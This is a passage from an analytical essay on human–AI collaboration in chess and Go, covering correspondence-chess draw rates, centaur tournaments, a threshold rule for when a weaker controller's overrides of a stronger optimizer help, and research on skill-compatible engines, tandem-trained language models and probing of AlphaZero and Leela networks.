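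He claims to have contributed less when playing Black. In three of his games from the final, his opponents chose lines that made a draw easy, and he let the computer find it. By his own account, then, human planning matters mainly when a player is trying to win, and the final had almost no wins. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* is more pessimistic than the magazine article and suggests that patient manoeuvring in fixed structures may be humans' main remaining hope.

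Others think the players mostly relay engine moves. In the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, Uski (2023) wrote that so many draws were no surprise with "17 SF [Stockfish] versions playing". Uri Blass's reply seems the most plausible account. He expected any win to come from somebody copying a move wrongly, but he doubted that every move was Stockfish's first choice. Many moves keep a draw, and players can choose one that Stockfish did not suggest as long as it does not evaluate it as a mistake. On this view, the players make real choices, but these hardly ever affect the result.

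Some people say they could draw with correspondence grandmasters by running Stockfish on a laptop, and Edwards challenges them to prove it. That would be the right experiment, but it cannot be run in championship play, where players must decide their own moves, so an openly unattended engine would break the rules.

He also argues that equipment matters a great deal, and blames the Russian team's poor result in a recent Olympiad on sanctions that cut off access to powerful computers. The 33rd final, which began in November 2022, makes this less convincing, because three of its ten joint champions were Russian. Either they found good computers anyway, or a finalist can draw without the best ones.

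### What draws can hide

The starting position in chess is probably a draw with good play, so these draws don't show that people add nothing. In the nineteenth century, Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, described this as the view of all experts. If this is right, a player can choose better moves than the opponent throughout a game and still only draw, as long as the opponent never makes a losing mistake.

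The draw rate limits how large an advantage can appear in the results. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts the rate at around 98% in many tournaments. A player who won all the other games would score 51%, a lead of only seven Elo points. At least 9% of games would need a winner for a player to match the colour-corrected 54.4% that centaurs scored against unattended engines in 2014.

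Even the seven points would be hard to detect. If two players are equal, the same player will win all six of six decisive games about one time in 32, so a result like that would be reasonable evidence of a difference. But at a 98% draw rate, it takes about 300 games to produce six decisive ones, and a world finalist plays 16 games over two or three years.

A lopsided result would not show how much the players add either, because both sides have engines. If Edwards had beaten Osipov, it would have suggested that Edwards and his computers were stronger than Osipov and his. To measure what the person adds, we would still have to compare the person and engine together with the same engine playing alone.

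Differences between the players in judgement, effort and equipment decided about a quarter of the games in the 24th final and none in the 33rd. Whatever one finalist now does better than another almost never changes a result from the normal starting position. If an unattended engine could draw with these players just as reliably, the person would be adding at most a few rating points. Edwards denies that it could, and the championship results can't show whether he is right.

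### Starting from a worse position

Starting games from a position that already favours one side can make skill visible again. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) does this to reduce the number of draws. If the opening puts White close to the border between a draw and a win, one slightly inferior move by either side can change the result. A person who finds better moves than the engine could then gain a point from them.

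The Welsh Correspondence Chess Federation and TCEC are trying this on the ICCF server. ICCF's *Unbalanced Openings Test Tournament 1 Section B* describes an event with two sections of seven players rated over 2,500, using openings that TCEC selected. Section B began on 1 September 2025 and has 42 games, so each pair meets twice. In November 2025, all 42 games were still in progress.

Making the openings too unbalanced would spoil the test. Harvey Williamson, who is playing in Section B, wrote in the forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (Uski, 2025) that 99% of the games would not be draws. If the side with the better position wins 99% of the time, and each player in a pair has that side once, then each player will win one game in about 98% of the pairs, and the match will be tied as often as a single game is now. The useful openings are those where the better side wins about half the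 time.

Even with better openings, the tournament would still need unattended engines among its entrants. Without them, its results can show that some teams are stronger than others, but not that any team is stronger than its engine alone.

Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist from Slovenia, would rather change the scoring. Nickel announced a 78-game trial of Rutar's system on the ICCF server, starting on 15 November 2025, with 13 players, ten of them correspondence grandmasters. A win counts 5–0. A draw counts 3–1 in favour of the player who finishes with more material, or 2–2 if material is equal. A rook against a knight is usually a draw, so the side with the rook would get three of the four points. Rutar expects this scoring to lead White to avoid lifeless openings, and Black to be pleased with 2–2.

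Commenting on Nickel's article, a reader objected that extra material is not always an advantage and players would stop making sacrifices. Grandmaster Karsten Müller replied that earlier tests had been promising and that he expected fewer equal draws.

Rutar's scoring could also give people a new way to contribute. A standard engine scores a dead draw with an extra knight the same as one with equal material, because both are worth half a point under normal rules. Under Rutar's rules, the first is worth 3 points and the second 2, so the engine's score becomes a worse proxy for what the player wants. A player who understands the difference can steer towards the better kind of draw, though that advantage would probably last only until somebody adapted an engine to the new scoring. If the trial produces clear winners, they may have been better at correcting for the engine's wrong objective than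 at finding stronger chess moves.

### Did the centaur period last 15 or 20 years?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used chess as a precedent in a February 2026 interview quoted in *The Chess Progression* (2026), an online compilation about AI and jobs. He said that after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, there was an era "15 or 20 years long" in which a human checking an AI's output could defeat any human or any AI alone. He said that era then ended, "and then it's just the machine".

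Slashdot's widely shared summary, *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*, places the human advantage "15 to 20 years ago", but 15 to 20 years was how long the period lasted.

If we count from Deep Blue's win in 1997, Amodei's era would have ended between 2012 and 2017, which is roughly right. The last direct evidence of a centaur lead dates from 2014, and the share of decisive games in the correspondence finals fell from 24% in the final that started in 2009 to 10% in the one that started in 2015.

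The rest of the claim is too strong. Tournaments with both centaurs and unattended engines only began in 2005, so they document a centaur lead for less than ten years. Althöfer's experiments suggest that people were already improving engines' play before 1997. Centaurs also did not reliably beat every engine during those years. An unattended Rybka came first in one freestyle qualifier, and centaurs only broke even against the private engine Cryptic in 2014.

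*The Chess Progression* goes further than Amodei and claims, without giving data, that human intervention now makes an engine's results worse. That may well be true of a club player who overrides Stockfish on instinct, but correspondence finalists, who check their moves with engines, played 126 games in the 33rd final with no losses except those caused by Dronov's death. If they were replacing engine moves with their own, it did not visibly hurt their results.

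Amodei thinks software engineering is now in its own centaur phase. Briefly's *Anthropic's CEO says we're in the 'centaur phase' of software engineering* quotes his view that demand for engineers may rise during this phase, but that the phase "may be very brief". Chess offers little help in estimating how long it will last. People stopped affecting chess results partly because two well-equipped sides almost always draw, and software has no equivalent of a draw.

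## What does a controller need to be good at?

A controller who accepts every recommendation does exactly as well as the optimizer. To do better, the controller has to replace some recommendations, and those replacements have to improve the overall result. Whether they do depends on how often they are right, and on how much a right one helps compared with how much a wrong one hurts.

### When an override pays

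Suppose the controller prefers a different option from the one the optimizer recommends. Let p be the probability that the controller's option really is better. If it is, overriding gains g. If it isn't, overriding costs c. On average, overriding therefore changes the result by

p × g − (1 − p) × c,

which is positive only when

p > c / (g + c).

If a wrong override does as much harm as a right one does good, the controller has to be right more than half the time when it overrides. If the harm is nine times as large as the good, it has to be right more than 90% of the time.

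Pauker and Kassirer derived the same rule for medicine in 1975, to find how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. Replacing B with g and H with c gives the override rule.

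A controller often can't put figures on g and c. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, start from p instead. If p is 20%, acting makes sense only if g is at least (1 − p)/p times c, which here is four times. One of their examples is a woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, who has about a 6% chance of developing them. Antibiotics would make sense only if leaving her untreated were at least about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. They doubt that it is, and suggest waiting. A controller can make the same rough comparison without knowing g or c exactly.

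A weak chess player directing a strong engine usually loses much more from a wrong override than they gain from a right one. If a right override gains a tenth of a pawn and a wrong one loses a whole pawn, the player has to be right more than about 91% of the time for overriding to help on average. Althöfer's 3-Hirn limited the loss from wrong overrides by letting the coordinator choose only between moves that two programs had proposed.

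The rule also limits how many mistakes a controller can make over a long run of decisions. Take an optimizer that makes 1,000 decisions and gets 950 right. The controller reviews them all and corrects 30 of the 50 errors. If the controller also overturns 20 correct answers, the total rises to 960. If it overturns 30, the total is back at 950, and if it overturns 50, the total falls to 930. (Replacing one wrong answer with another changes nothing.)

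The controller breaks even when it overrides 30 correct answers, which is only 3.2% of the 950. A controller that catches most of the errors and leaves 96% of the correct answers alone still ends up with 942 correct, which is worse than doing nothing. At break-even, 30 of the 60 overrides are right, so p is 50%, which matches the rule for equal gains and losses.

The tolerable rate of false overrides shrinks as the optimizer improves, even if the controller goes on catching 60% of its errors:

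| Optimizer's accuracy | Errors in 10,000 decisions | Errors corrected | Correct answers the controller can overturn before losing overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 600 | 6.7% |
| 95% | 500 | 300 | 3.2% |
| 99% | 100 | 60 | 0.61% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 6 | 0.06% |

If the optimizer is 99.9% accurate and the controller catches 60% of its errors, the controller can overturn about one correct answer in 1,700 before it introduces more errors than it fixes. The real limit is probably lower, because the errors that remain in a better optimizer are likely to be harder to spot, so the controller would catch fewer than 60% of them.

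Unequal stakes can relax the limit a great deal. If the optimizer is right with probability a and the controller corrects a share s of its errors, the tolerable rate is

s × (1 − a)/a × g/c.

If correcting an error helps ten times as much as a wrong override hurts, the controller in the first example can overturn 300 (32%) of the correct answers before it does more harm than good. A person who can stop a dangerous plan may therefore be worth having despite many false alarms, as long as stopping a good plan does little harm.

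### Being right when the optimizer disagrees

The probability p is easy to overestimate because it is the controller's chance of being right *when the optimizer disagrees*, which can be far lower than the controller's overall accuracy.

Suppose all decisions are yes-or-no, the controller is right 80% of the time, the optimizer is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 decisions, both are right 760 times and both are wrong 10 times. They disagree in the other 230, and the controller is right in only 40 of those, or 17%, despite its 80% record overall. Overriding the optimizer in every disagreement would do more good than harm only if a right override gained more than 4.75 times as much as a wrong one lost.

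Overriding the optimizer only when very confident helps if the controller's and optimizer's errors are independent, but a controller usually can't count on that. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) studied yes-or-no decisions made by parties whose confidence is perfectly calibrated. For example, when such a party is 90% confident, it is right exactly 90% of the time. They proved that any fixed rule for combining these parties' judgements will, in some situations, do worse than the *least* accurate party alone, unless the rule essentially always follows the same party.

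For example, suppose an optimizer and a controller answer the same 200 questions, and the team follows whichever is more confident.

The optimizer is 85% confident on all 200 questions and gets 170 right. The controller is 90% confident on the first hundred and gets 90 right, then 80% confident on the second hundred and gets 80 right. Both get 170 right, and both have confidence that exactly matches their accuracy.

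But suppose the optimizer got all of the first hundred right and only 70 of the second. The team follows the controller on the first hundred and gets 90 right, then follows the optimizer on the second hundred and gets 70 right. Its total is 160, ten fewer than either would have got alone. On the first hundred, the controller's 90% confidence was accurate on average, but the controller was wrong every time it disagreed with the optimizer.

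The theorem shows that knowing one's own reliability isn't enough, but it is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that combining judgements usually fails. Peng and colleagues identify what would help. One possibility is independent errors, though nobody can guarantee these between a person and a machine. Another is a record of each party's past predictions and the actual outcomes, from which the controller can learn in which disagreements it tends to be right.

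The theorem has one exception. If a calibrated controller is completely certain, the optimizer's opinion cannot change the odds, so the controller can safely override it. Peng and colleagues suggest that one party could make the decisions while the other corrects only obvious mistakes. High confidence is not enough for this, since even 95% confidence can be badly wrong among the cases where the other party disagrees. A weak controller will rarely be certain about the best chess move, but it may well be certain about the goal.

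### Does it help to be a strong chess player?

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) tested whether skill at the optimizer's own task helps a controller by following the same people through three kinds of chess tournament. Players were unaided in conventional tournaments and could consult an engine in centaur tournaments. In engine tournaments, the engine played by itself after a person had selected and tuned it.

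The researchers collected data on every official centaur and engine tournament up to 2017 and identified 112 players who belonged to the international chess federation. The players' ratings averaged slightly above 1800, and their engines' ratings averaged 3155. The main regressions, which estimate how each factor relates to winning, drawing or losing, cover 4,929 conventional games, 905 centaur games and 122 engine games.

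In conventional games, a rating 183 points higher (one standard deviation) raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points and lowered the chance of losing by about 16. In centaur games, the player's rating had no detectable effect on winning, but the same 183-point difference was associated with a chance of losing perhaps two percentage points lower. In engine games, the rating had no detectable effect on winning or losing.

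Past success with engines predicted results better. Krakowski and colleagues scored each player on earlier results in centaur tournaments, and a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 7.6 percentage point higher chance of winning a centaur game. Success in earlier engine tournaments predicted fewer losses in later ones. The engine's rating didn't predict results in either format, probably because nearly everyone could get a strong engine cheaply or for free.

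This fits Kasparov's claim that a good process matters more than chess strength, and the evidence covers far more games than the one tournament he was writing about. But the data do not show what the successful players were good at. Krakowski and colleagues suggest it was choosing and tuning engines, preparing opening databases and surprising opponents. They also found that players who had used more engines lost fewer centaur games. However, they did not control for hardware. A player with a powerful computer would probably do well in tournament after tournament, and that would look like skill in this analysis.

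The winners' backgrounds are suggestive too. The researchers traced 12 of the 20 people who had won centaur or engine tournaments, and ten of them had studied computer science, data science or software engineering. Only six had an official chess rating, averaging 1994. But without the same information about the losers, we can't tell whether programmers were more likely to win or just entered more often.

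Players also chose which tournaments to enter. The average rating in centaur events fell from 2462 in 2005 to 1928 in 2014, so strong players seem to have gradually left. Krakowski and colleagues repeated the analysis for 2005 to 2008, before most of this decline, and got similar results.

Draws hide differences between players here too. They made up 39% of conventional games, 54% of centaur games and 77% of engine games, so some of the fall in the value of chess skill may reflect the draws. Krakowski and colleagues ran a separate Bayesian test, which favoured the view that chess skill had no material effect in centaur and engine games. Still, they go slightly too far in calling chess skill obsolete, because players in centaur games also won a little less often against higher-rated opponents.

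The engine tournaments provide the weakest evidence. When the researchers added the engines' ratings to the analysis, only 74 games had complete data, and past success no longer had a statistically significant effect. The effect was also not significant in those 74 games without the ratings, so the small sample was the cause. The claim that chess skill is a disadvantage in managing engines rests on 84 observations, and the effect falls just short of the usual threshold for significance.

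Finally, both sides in a centaur game had engines, so the study can't show whether even the best players improved on an engine playing alone.

### Choosing between two players

The human in a centaur team does many things at once, so it is hard to tell which of them matter. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) simulated the whole team to isolate one of these jobs, choosing between two recommendations.

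Each team paired a self-taught Leela network with Maia, the network that imitates human players, in its version for players rated 1900. Neither was allowed to search ahead. The team played any move they agreed on, and a manager chose between their moves when they disagreed. The opponent was an older version of Stockfish searching one ply ahead. Each team played 1,000 games, taking both colours from 500 opening positions.

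In the main experiment, the Leela network was about as strong as Maia. The team's score depended heavily on the manager (the Elo gains are calculated from the scores):

| Who chose the moves | Average points per game | Elo gain over Maia alone |
|---|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.3515 | −36 |
| Maia alone | 0.3995 | 0 |
| Chess expert searching one ply | 0.4775 | 55 |
| Chess expert, best result at any depth | 0.501 | 71 |
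| Manager trained only on outcomes | 0.5435 | 101 |
| Oracle | 0.799 | 310 |

Choosing at random gave a score between Maia's and Leela's, so mixing the two players did nothing useful by itself. This matches the result of Althöfer's coin-flipping test.

The chess expert was a newer version of Stockfish, which scored both proposed moves and picked the better one. The team barely improved when the expert searched 15 plies ahead instead of one, although at that depth it would have scored 0.942 by playing the games itself. It was therefore much stronger than either team member, like a grandmaster choosing between two amateurs' suggestions, so we can learn little from its results about a weak controller directing a strong optimizer.

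The expert did poorly for its strength because it evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself. It could pick a move that was excellent with perfect follow-up, which Maia or Leela would then have to find. Shoresh and Loewenstein call this the curse of knowledge.

The manager trained on outcomes is a better model of a weak controller. It was a neural network that started with no knowledge of chess and chose between Maia and Leela by looking only at the position, not at the moves they proposed. To train it, the researchers took positions where the two disagreed, played the game out from each one's move, and gave the network the label of whose move led to the better result. They then repeated the process, using the improved manager to choose between Maia and Leela for the remaining moves. The network therefore learned from the kind of joint record that Peng and colleagues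 say a controller needs.

It beat the expert by about 30 Elo points, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers could replay disagreements from more than 28,000 openings, which is more feedback than most human controllers could get. They always used the same two players and the same opponent, and did not test whether the manager could work with others.

The oracle indicates how much good choices could achieve. Whenever Maia and Leela disagreed, it played the game forward from each move, using the opponent's program for the replies, and chose the move with the better result. This is impossible in a real game because it requires knowing in advance how the opponent will answer every move. It probably also let the oracle steer towards that particular opponent's mistakes, so the 0.799 partly measures knowledge of the opponent as well as better judgement about the two team members.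 But the oracle followed only one continuation from each move, so a perfect version could have scored higher.

### How much chess does the manager need?

Shoresh and Loewenstein examined which squares the outcome-trained manager gave most weight to. It favoured occupied squares over empty ones, and pieces under attack over safe ones. It gave no extra weight to the moves Maia and Leela recommended. They conclude that the manager had learned some chess, but used it to judge which player suited the position rather than which move was better. These weights are only indirect evidence of how a network reaches its decisions, so their reading is plausible rather than demonstrated.

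They also looked for a simple rule that a person could use. They described each position by 15 features that chess players would recognise, such as the number of attacking moves available and how freely the king could move. No single feature separated the positions where the manager chose Maia from those where it chose Leela, and a weighted sum of the features chose the same player every time. A deep network using the same features reached 0.47, so the features contained relevant information, but not in a form that anyone could turn into advice.

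Shoresh and Loewenstein argue from this that people who direct engines should still learn the game. They can be right even though Krakowski and colleagues found that chess ratings hardly matter, because all the players in that study belonged to the chess federation and their average rating was that of a decent club player. The study can show that a master's knowledge adds little to a club player's, but not that somebody who barely knows the rules would do as well.

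### When one player is much stronger

Most controllers direct an optimizer that is far better than they are, so the experiments with unequal teams are more important. Shoresh and Loewenstein kept Maia and paired it with three successively stronger Leela networks. They also strengthened the opponent each time, so that Leela alone always scored close to 0.5. The managers now had to find the positions where Maia, the weaker player, had the better move.

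With the least unequal team, both practical managers still did better than Leela alone, and this time the chess expert did better than the manager trained on outcomes. With the two teams that were more unequal, neither manager did better than Leela alone. The oracle still achieved considerable gains with those teams, so Maia did sometimes have the better move, but the managers couldn't identify when.

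The oracle rarely chose the weaker player. Shoresh and Loewenstein infer that the weaker player's useful contributions are concentrated in a few important decisions. The bottom rows of the override table show the same difficulty. When the stronger party is nearly always right, a manager has to find a handful of exceptions, with few examples to learn from, while leaving almost everything else alone.

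None of these teams included a person, and the managers could only choose between two finished recommendations. In a real centaur, the person can have the engine search a particular move more deeply, as Edwards did in his correspondence games, so these managers' failure doesn't rule out better methods.

### Building an optimizer for a weaker partner

Another approach is to change the optimizer so that the controller needs less skill. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes chess engines built to play well alongside a much weaker partner. The partner was a version of Maia that imitates players rated 1100 on Lichess, who are better than only about a fifth of the site's users.

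They used two formats. In the first, a coin flip before every move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it, and the two cannot consult. In the second, called hand and brain, the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses the move. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he plays the brain with a weaker hand, he often picks inferior moves that suit his partner better.

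The opposing team always consisted of Leela and the same weak Maia. This Leela could search ahead, and the researchers put its strength at around 3050. They tried three designs for the strong partner:

| Strong partner | How it works | Coin-flip format | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Searches ahead using Maia's own judgement of moves and positions | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
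| Expector | Averages over the moves its partner and opponents are likely to make next | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | Leela, retrained on 10,000 games between mixed teams | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% |

The last column is for the coin-flip versions, and another table in the paper gives slightly different hand-and-brain scores for the last two designs. All three beat the team led by Leela in both formats, although Leela beat them by a wide margin in ordinary chess. Weakness alone doesn't explain these wins, because a team with Maia in both roles scored only 7.5% in the coin-flip format and 27.5% in hand and brain.

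In the coin-flip format, the expector's own moves were slightly worse than Leela's. They lost an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning probability each, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But the expector's weak partner lost only 3.37 points a move, while Leela's weak partner lost 4.21. The improvement in the partner's moves was four times as large as the decline in the expector's own. Leela, like Shoresh and Loewenstein's expert manager, played as if somebody equally strong would make the next move.

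Some of this gain came from setting traps for the weak player on the other team, which would not help a controller who only wants a partner that is easier to work with. Hamade and colleagues separated the two effects by building one version of the expector that only set traps and another that only helped its partner. The first scored 62.5% and the second 57.0%, so helping the partner was useful even without the traps.

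An engine also has to suit its particular partner. The tree engine built for an 1100-rated partner scored only 41.5% in the coin-flip format when its partner was the 1900 version of Maia. The expector and the attuned engine each scored 44% with a weakened Stockfish that was as strong as the original partner but played in a different style and made different kinds of mistakes.

Results with imitations of individual people were more encouraging. Hamade and colleagues paired the expector with models of 23 Lichess players, and it used only a generic Maia of similar strength to predict each one's moves. Its median score was 53.3%, and it beat Leela's team by a statistically significant margin with 18 of the 23 models. No real people took part, though, and a person might adapt to the engine in ways that a fixed imitation can't.

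### From chess to language models

*Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) applied the coin-flip idea to written solutions of school maths problems. During training, a stronger model and a weaker one took random turns at producing the next word. Training reinforced the solutions that reached the correct answer, which rewarded the stronger model for writing text that the weaker one could continue.

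The stronger model had learned to mark its calculations with a notation that the weaker one didn't use. The notation appeared in 99% of the stronger model's answers before tandem training and in none after 20 updates. It stayed at 99% when the researchers trained the model by the same method without a partner, so the partner caused the drop.

With this change, accuracy fell from 39% to 33%, still well above the weaker model's 24%, and it fell further with more training. West and colleagues attribute the drop to the training method, which discarded failed solutions and so favoured easy problems. Accuracy also fell when they trained the model alone, and later changes to the method prevented much of the loss. The experiment used small models from 2023, and dropping a piece of notation is a much simpler adjustment than making a difficult argument easy to follow.

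In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) moved to competition maths and a newer model, Qwen3-4B. The strong and weak partners started as identical copies, and the researchers trained only one. They compared the trained partner with another copy trained in the standard way, by rewarding correct answers it produced alone.

The two trained models did about equally well by themselves. Each then alternated with the untrained copy, one reasoning step at a time, and was scored on how often at least one of four attempts succeeded. The standard model kept 94.3% of its solo score and the tandem-trained model kept 99.8%. Unlike the chess engines, the tandem-trained model became a better partner without becoming noticeably worse alone. But the gap between the partners was much smaller than in chess, and even the standard model lost only about 6%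 of its score.

Even a perfect handoff would not show that the controller understood what the optimizer wrote. Jiao and colleagues point out that the weaker model may instead succeed by correcting errors or reasoning partly on its own.

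## Can the controller understand the optimizer's choices?

A chess player can understand an engine's move by following it, explaining it or predicting it. Following means playing through the engine's line to see where it leads. Explaining means stating why the line works. Predicting means saying what the engine will play in a new position before seeing its move.

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) gives a chess example in which the reason for a move appears only later. White could move a bishop to e3 at once. AlphaZero instead moved it to g5, let Black attack it with a pawn move to h6, and only then retreated to e3. Soon afterwards, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White is better after this exchange because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable; without that pawn move,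 White would be losing.

Anyone who knows the rules can follow this line. It is much harder to explain why White is better without a queen. To predict AlphaZero's play, a person would have had to find the detour through g5 unaided, and one of the world's best grandmasters studied the position and chose the direct move to e3 instead.

The controller can test its understanding without trusting an explanation only by predicting the engine's choice before seeing it, then checking whether the prediction was right. Replaying a line of moves shows where it leads, but the engine's choice also depends on all the lines it rejected. An explanation can be convincing but wrong, and a controller that could reliably tell when this happens would have little need for the explanation.

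Correct predictions don't prove that the controller understands the engine's choices, since a second copy of the engine would also predict every move. A person who could predict every move would play as well as the engine, so a weaker controller can at most predict certain kinds of choice, such as when the engine will give up material.

### Finding familiar concepts in a network

A neural-network engine turns a position into numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers called activations. The last activations give a probability for every legal move and an expected result. Nobody labels what the activations represent, but probing can test whether a simple formula recovers a familiar concept from them.

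McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed a network that had learned only from games against itself. They worked in four steps:

1. They wrote a program to compute each concept from the board. For example, it returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They wrote 116 such concepts and took others from the scoring rules of an older Stockfish.
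2. They ran up to 100,000 positions from human games through the network and recorded the activations at one layer.
3. They fitted a weight w to each activation z, so that w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b came as close as possible to the concept's value. A penalty on large weights kept the formula short. The network itself stayed unchanged.
4. They tested the formula on 30,000 new positions, then repeated the process for every layer and for versions of the network saved during training.

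The formula has to be simple, because a powerful one could compute the concept from the board by itself. McGrath and colleagues guarded against this by also fitting it to the raw board and to an untrained network.

Researchers recovered many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network, including whether the player is in check and whether they can capture the opponent's queen. Most became much easier to recover after about 32,000 of the million training steps. When the researchers predicted AlphaZero's evaluation from piece counts alone, the weight on each piece settled near the value that beginners learn.

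However, a concept can be present in the activations without affecting the move. The recovery scores also mostly stopped rising about halfway through the network's 20 layers, and some fell after that. McGrath and colleagues also extracted patterns without choosing concepts first, and most of those from the later layers remained unexplained. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a similar decline in a different network of grandmaster strength. The accuracy of recovering human concepts fell from up to 85% in the early layers to 50–65% in the deeper ones. Human chess vocabulary seems to describe how these networks represent the board better than how they choose moves.

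### What the network uses

Researchers can test whether a network uses a piece of information by altering that information and seeing whether the output changes. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, did this with Leela's network to find out whether it had learned to look ahead internally or relied on rules of thumb about the current position. They switched off the engine's search, so the network had to choose a move from the current position alone. Without search, it still reaches a rating above 2600 on Lichess.

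The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not. In each puzzle, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. The researchers made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, and recorded the network's activations on the changed position. They then copied the activations for a single square into the network while it processed the original position.

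The network's choice of first move depended heavily on its activations at the square where the player's second move would land. Replacing them at one of the later layers lowered the odds of the correct first move by an average factor of about 6.5, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's own destination, would typically have cut it only to about 37%. A probe could also identify the second move's destination 92% of the time, compared with 15% in an untrained copy of the network.

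This is good evidence that the network looks ahead in these puzzles. But Jenner and colleagues selected hard puzzles that it solved, so the result may not hold for ordinary positions, and they did not work out the network's full procedure. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found information in the network about positions up to seven moves ahead and signs that it considers several lines. How far ahead it looked depended heavily on the position.

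### Teaching concepts that have no name

Probing can only find concepts that somebody has thought to look for. Schut and colleagues tried to find concepts that chess players don't have. They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. For each position, they collected the line AlphaZero's search chose and some inferior lines.

They then looked for a direction, meaning a list of weights v, one per activation. Multiplying the weights by a position's activations z and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the position shows the concept. The direction had to satisfy

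v · z(preferred line) ≥ v · z(inferior line)

at every step of the lines. (For concepts that a good plan avoids, the inequality is reversed.) Among the directions that satisfied this, they chose the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to leave most weights at zero.

Most directions found this way are useless, so the researchers applied two filters. The first kept concepts that another network could learn. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept directions that were easier to reconstruct from the activations in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. It removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

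Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
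|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, but the evidence is weaker than the totals suggest. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because whole-number changes with this pattern and average must have a standard error of at least about 0.3. The average gain is therefore less than three standard errors above zero, not the seven implied by the published figures.

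The study also had no control group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions. The researchers did make that comparison with the student network, which improved much less after training on random positions. Without a human control group, nobody can tell whether the grandmasters learned particular concepts or just to expect strange moves from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players this strong are less prone to it. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems fair.

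If the gain is real, the grandmasters became better at predicting AlphaZero without anyone explaining its moves or naming or describing the concepts behind them. The researchers tried to describe the concept behind the bishop manoeuvre but admitted that their description might not capture it. A controller could perhaps learn to anticipate an optimizer from examples in the same way, but an 1800-rated player would probably learn much less from these examples than a world champion did.

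### Did Go players learn or copy?

Professional Go offers a much larger, though less controlled, test of whether people learn from superhuman programs. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and other strong programs followed within about a year. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used the program KataGo to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. A move's score is 100 minus the number of percentage points of winning probability it loses compared with KataGo's choice. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the player scores 97.

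Decision quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply. Players also left known sequences earlier. Shin and colleagues marked the first move in each game that produced a sequence not already in the records. Before the programs appeared, these novel moves scored about 0.61 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, other moves improved by about 0.60 points and novel moves by about 1.11, which made novel moves nearly as good as the others. The gains per move are small, but they add up over the 30 moves each player makes in the first 60, the part of the game the researchers examined.

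Players could have achieved all this by memorising the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested that explanation in several ways:

- About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice. When the researchers removed these, the remaining moves still showed a similar improvement.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that had never occurred before, so players could no longer rely on a memorised one. Their moves improved at this stage too.
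- Moves made just after an opponent left KataGo's preferred sequence also improved.
- Adding 600,000 computer-generated moves to the earlier records, so that copied moves would no longer count as novel, hardly changed the rise in novelty.

These tests rule out simple copying as the whole explanation, but not partial copying, such as imitating a program's common corner pattern in a slightly different setting. The study also grades play with KataGo, which resembles the programs the professionals learned from. Regan's first grading of the freestyle games, which used Rybka, had a similar problem. And because the study compares periods rather than players with and without access to the programs, it can't prove that the programs caused the improvement, though the timing makes this very likely. Still, professionals seem to have learned something that carried over to positions they had never seen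 the programs play.

### Can a language model explain the move?

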